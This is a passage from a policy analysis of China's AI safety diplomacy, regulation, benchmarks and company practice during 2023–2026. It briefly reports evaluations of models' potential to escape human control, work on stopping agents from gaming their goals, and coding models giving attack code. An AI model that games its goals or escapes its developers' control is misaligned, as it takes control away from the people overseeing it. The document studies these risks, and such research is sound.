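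This reluctance counts somewhat against the idea that worry about AI risk drives China's diplomacy. American and Chinese companies make the most capable models, so if either government were mainly worried about severe harm, it would have reason to seek talks with the other. China instead put more effort into forums where it could win the support of developing countries. Its anger over chip controls may partly explain this, but that would mean it was willing to let a trade dispute delay safety talks.

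At the May summit, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on "AI guardrails". Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warned American negotiators that ideological control and the regime's security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety. If she is right, the two sides could agree on the need for guardrails while having different dangers in mind.

In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and the two governments agreed to continue their talks on AI safety, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A few days later Xi visited the White House and again called for AI to remain under human control. That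 morning Trump had written that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Xi's language let Beijing appear the responsible party, while easier access to chips remained one of his main requests. By the end of the visit the leaders had agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

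Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions again. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is more specific than most of what China had said since 2023, but the description comes from the American side, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to approving a list.

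### What would a telling statement contain?

A government can worry about AI risk and pursue its own interests at the same time. Sheehan recalls that during the Cold War the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because some safety measures are worth having even in a rival's hands. American motives in the current talks are mixed too. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This self-interest doesn't show that American concern about AI is insincere, and neither would similar self-interest on China's part.

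Almost any Chinese statement on AI serves some Chinese interest, so identifying that interest does little to show whether China is concerned about AI risk. A statement would be better evidence of concern if a government seeking only influence had no reason to make it. For example, China could name a dangerous capability, such as a model copying itself to other computers without permission, and say which test result would stop a Chinese company from releasing the model. It could also let foreign experts check the results, and keep the promise even if the United States kept its chip controls.

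China's statements from 2023 to 2026 contain very little of this. The warning thresholds in CnAISDA's English launch document come closest, but the document gives no numbers and CnAISDA has no power over companies.

The proposed incident channel could be a better test. If China agreed to tell Washington whenever a Chinese developer lost control of a model, it would give a rival embarrassing information about its industry. But it would receive American warnings in return, and since the American models are ahead, China might learn more than it disclosed.

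## Have Chinese warnings about AI risk led to rules, tests and safer company practice?

Concordia AI has argued that Chinese warnings about AI risk have led to rules, tests and safer company practice. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Tse, 2025), an article for Time magazine, cited several government actions. China's national emergency plan names AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before companies launch generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. In the first half of 2025, China issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years combined. Tse also wrote that the number of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Concordia's annual report, last published in July 2026, documents this activity in more detail.

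Some of these steps cost companies money, but only part of the list concerns AI safety. The assessments and removals enforce rules that deal largely with online content, and a count of standards doesn't show what the standards require. The research papers are the most direct evidence of work on severe risks, though they don't show that developers use the methods they describe.

The emergency plan is easier to follow up. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI incidents. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted that the guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks and that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no binding obligations for developers. Its assessment is noticeably more guarded than the one in Tse's article, which he wrote to change American minds.

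### TC260's framework

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it each September since. Companies don't have to follow it. The CAC guided the project, and contributors to the 2025 version included Alibaba and Huawei.

The second version expanded its material on weapons and, as Sheehan and Singer reported, warned that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It told developers not to train models on sensitive data about these subjects. To guard against loss of control, it recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and said humans should keep the final decision. It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For these risks, it recommended only assessing more carefully how flaws spread from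 one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

Sheehan and Singer expected the framework to matter because the first version had produced results quickly. Within four months TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the standards that took effect were about labelling AI-generated content, which the CAC already wanted to control, so they are a poor guide to how soon the passages on weapons or human control will become requirements. Sheehan and Singer themselves judged that China was still giving more weight to development than to risk.

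In March 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety, which Concordia saw as a further sign that the subject was a priority. A group that also covered quantum computing had previously done most of this work. The new group's chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". According to AI Safety in China, the priorities TC260 published days later included AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), guardrails, human-like chatbots and personal data. The list did not mention loss of control or biological weapons by name, although work on agents could cover loss of control.

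The third version of the framework came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, and Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China discussed it as a clue to the coming talks. Sheehan and Singer had concluded that the second version was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations the following week. Earlier in September 2026, AI Safety in China had reported that the CAC flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. The CAC's warning may matter more than another version of the framework, because the CAC can write binding rules.

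So far China has written few rules about severe harm. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue more binding law after its generative AI rules, and instead kept its influence through the yearly framework. A later regulation on companion chatbots bans virtual partners for minors, but the final text dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

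Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, described China's regulatory system as flexible. Regulators made registration and testing compulsory to control information, then used the same tools for companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents. They could presumably add tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way. But Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview (summarised by Ding in ChinAI, March 2026) that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reporting to the government.

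Chinese legal scholars have proposed stronger government powers over AI. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the law to let the central government suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. AI Safety in China reported his proposal in late 2025, but added that legislators did not seem to regard a general AI law as urgent. Meanwhile, courts may put some pressure on AI companies. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

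### Ding checks back

Most coverage of Chinese safety tests appears when an organisation announces them. In June 2025, Ding used his ChinAI newsletter to revisit three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that Chinese organisations launched in 2023 and 2024.

| Benchmark | Developer | Launched | Ding's finding in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group | September 2023 | Last updated in January 2024 |
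| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | Last updated in December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT | April 2024 | New results every quarter |

SuperCLUE had meanwhile posted updates to its other benchmarks about once a week, so the group had not simply run out of staff or money. Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, since he might have missed something and companies could run some of the tests themselves. He also thought CAICT's tests had narrowed. The original set included questions about a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity, while the early 2025 results covered only hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up.

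In March 2026 Ding withdrew the claim about CAICT because he had missed its July 2025 evaluation of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia wrote a few weeks later that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. Ding therefore seems to have retracted slightly too much, since CAICT was testing for more in 2025 than he had thought, but for less than it had announced in 2024.

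Ding took the ratings from a CAICT research report of November 2025, which he called a 40-page PDF. Concordia described a 58-page CAICT report released on 24 November. The page counts differ, but both reports contain the same ratings of the same 15 models, so they are very probably the same document. A CAICT slide presentation with a similar title, which Ding covered earlier in ChinAI, appears to be separate.

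Ding, who had read about half the report, was struck by the test results and by how many of them were anonymous. In one, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. Concordia focused instead on how CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control "medium-low priority", judging the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

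That ranking shows where CAICT expects to put its effort, though it doesn't mean CAICT dismisses the risk. CAICT also wrote that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasize frontier risks more. This statement from a government think tank supports Colville's account of Chinese testing.

In the coding tests, however, a state body checked leading Chinese models for a serious form of misuse that had little to do with censorship, and it published the unflattering results. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attack prompts.

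In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas, and Concordia said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing harmful tasks. This may be because developers have had more practice with content controls, which the CAC has required for years.

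### What the companies have done

Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy among the other signatories. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 but was missing from a renewed version in July 2025. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, from late 2025, says that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy and that DeepSeek had released its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but the Seoul signatories had promised openness.

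The China Media Project has also criticised Chinese models for weak safeguards, and CAICT's coding results point the same way.

Concordia runs its own tests of whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and of whether they show signs that they could escape control. Early results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* show that the highest risk score among the models rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, rose sharply and then fell in at least some areas.

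Concordia's results for early 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its platform in July, so these scores are harder to compare with the earlier ones. Still, Concordia had little reason to exaggerate these findings, because it has an interest in presenting Chinese safety work favourably.

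By autumn 2026 some companies were changing how they worked. The newsletter reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, work at DeepSeek on stopping AI agents from gaming their goals, and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It is unclear how much the new department will do.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the Beijing start-up Moonshot said in October that it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model while trying to preserve general coding skill. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If its account is accurate, Moonshot gave up an ability that some customers would have wanted, which is better evidence than a pledge. But its aim would allow it to release a model with any hacking ability that another model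 already has.

### Limits on open models

Moonshot made its announcement eight days after the government proposed new export controls. A company can't remove data from a model's training in a week, so Moonshot may well have been responding to earlier pressure. CNAS (2026) recounts a Reuters report from early July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models.

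In the DigiChina forum on Xi's July speech, Arcesati asked whether such limits would come from concern about alignment or from fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad. The July discussions suggested fear of leaks. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials were considering whether to treat the theft or leaking of model technology as a national security offence and whether to restrict funding for AI start-ups. The United States had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June, which gave Beijing an example to copy or respond to.

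The October draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of designs for advanced AI chips and of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted Chinese analysts who described the revision as a way to keep core technologies from leaving the country. In this respect the draft looks like ordinary industrial protection.

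The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering software vulnerabilities. The stated worry is that attackers could use them against critical infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. Preventing misuse is part of AI safety but separate from alignment, so it is a third possibility beyond Arcesati's two. A good deal of the draft protects know-how, and some of it protects against cyberattacks. Nothing reported about it suggests worry that a model might disobey its developers.

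The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through the companies' own servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This exemption is consistent with either motive, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers protects its technology and can also watch for dangerous requests and cut off the people who make them.

Few specialists expected the draft to end open releases, and Concordia said it would not. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of open models but had not yet done so. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* raised the possibility of a graded system for managing risks. CNAS warned that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, judgments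 about which open models are safe could be wrong. The gaps in CAICT's testing would therefore matter a good deal.

In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because the government could have stopped companies from releasing them and didn't. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. The malware provisions two months later fit that prediction well.

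### Do developers act once they catch up?

Remarks Webster heard in 2025 suggest that Chinese concern has been weak because American models were ahead. If so, companies and officials will probably do more as Chinese models improve. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) makes a related argument, that the government's AI policy moves in cycles depending on how far ahead or behind the leaders think China is.

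There is little evidence from 2025 that Chinese warnings about AI risk led to better tests or safer company practice. Singer and Sheehan wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model had put Chinese AI at the global frontier early that year. Yet by October the Chinese signatories had not fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and CAICT's published tests had narrowed. The companies might have needed more time.

The events of 2026 fit better. By July, GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE. Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that stricter regulation might be close. The staged release, Moonshot's restrictions and the malware controls all followed within about four months. But Webster cites an American and British government assessment from July that still put leading Chinese models significantly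 behind in offensive cyber capability.

Other causes could explain the same timing, including the American restrictions and the preparations for Xi's visit to Washington. The spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent that became hugely popular in China early in 2026, is a useful comparison. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in February. By late March the national cybersecurity response team and the Ministry of State Security had published warnings too, and TC260 soon drafted a security guide. Officials acted because many people in China were already using the software and its dangers were easy to see, so their response did not depend on a Chinese company reaching the frontier.

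Chinese action on AI risk has so far mostly concerned cyberattacks and agents, where the harm is already visible. That visibility may explain the pattern better than Chinese companies' catching up with the frontier does. If being near the frontier were enough, companies should have made progress on loss of control as well as on misuse, but Concordia's early-2026 tests found that they had not. CAICT's method of ranking risks would produce much the same pattern, because it gives lower priority to dangers that seem unlikely to arrive soon.
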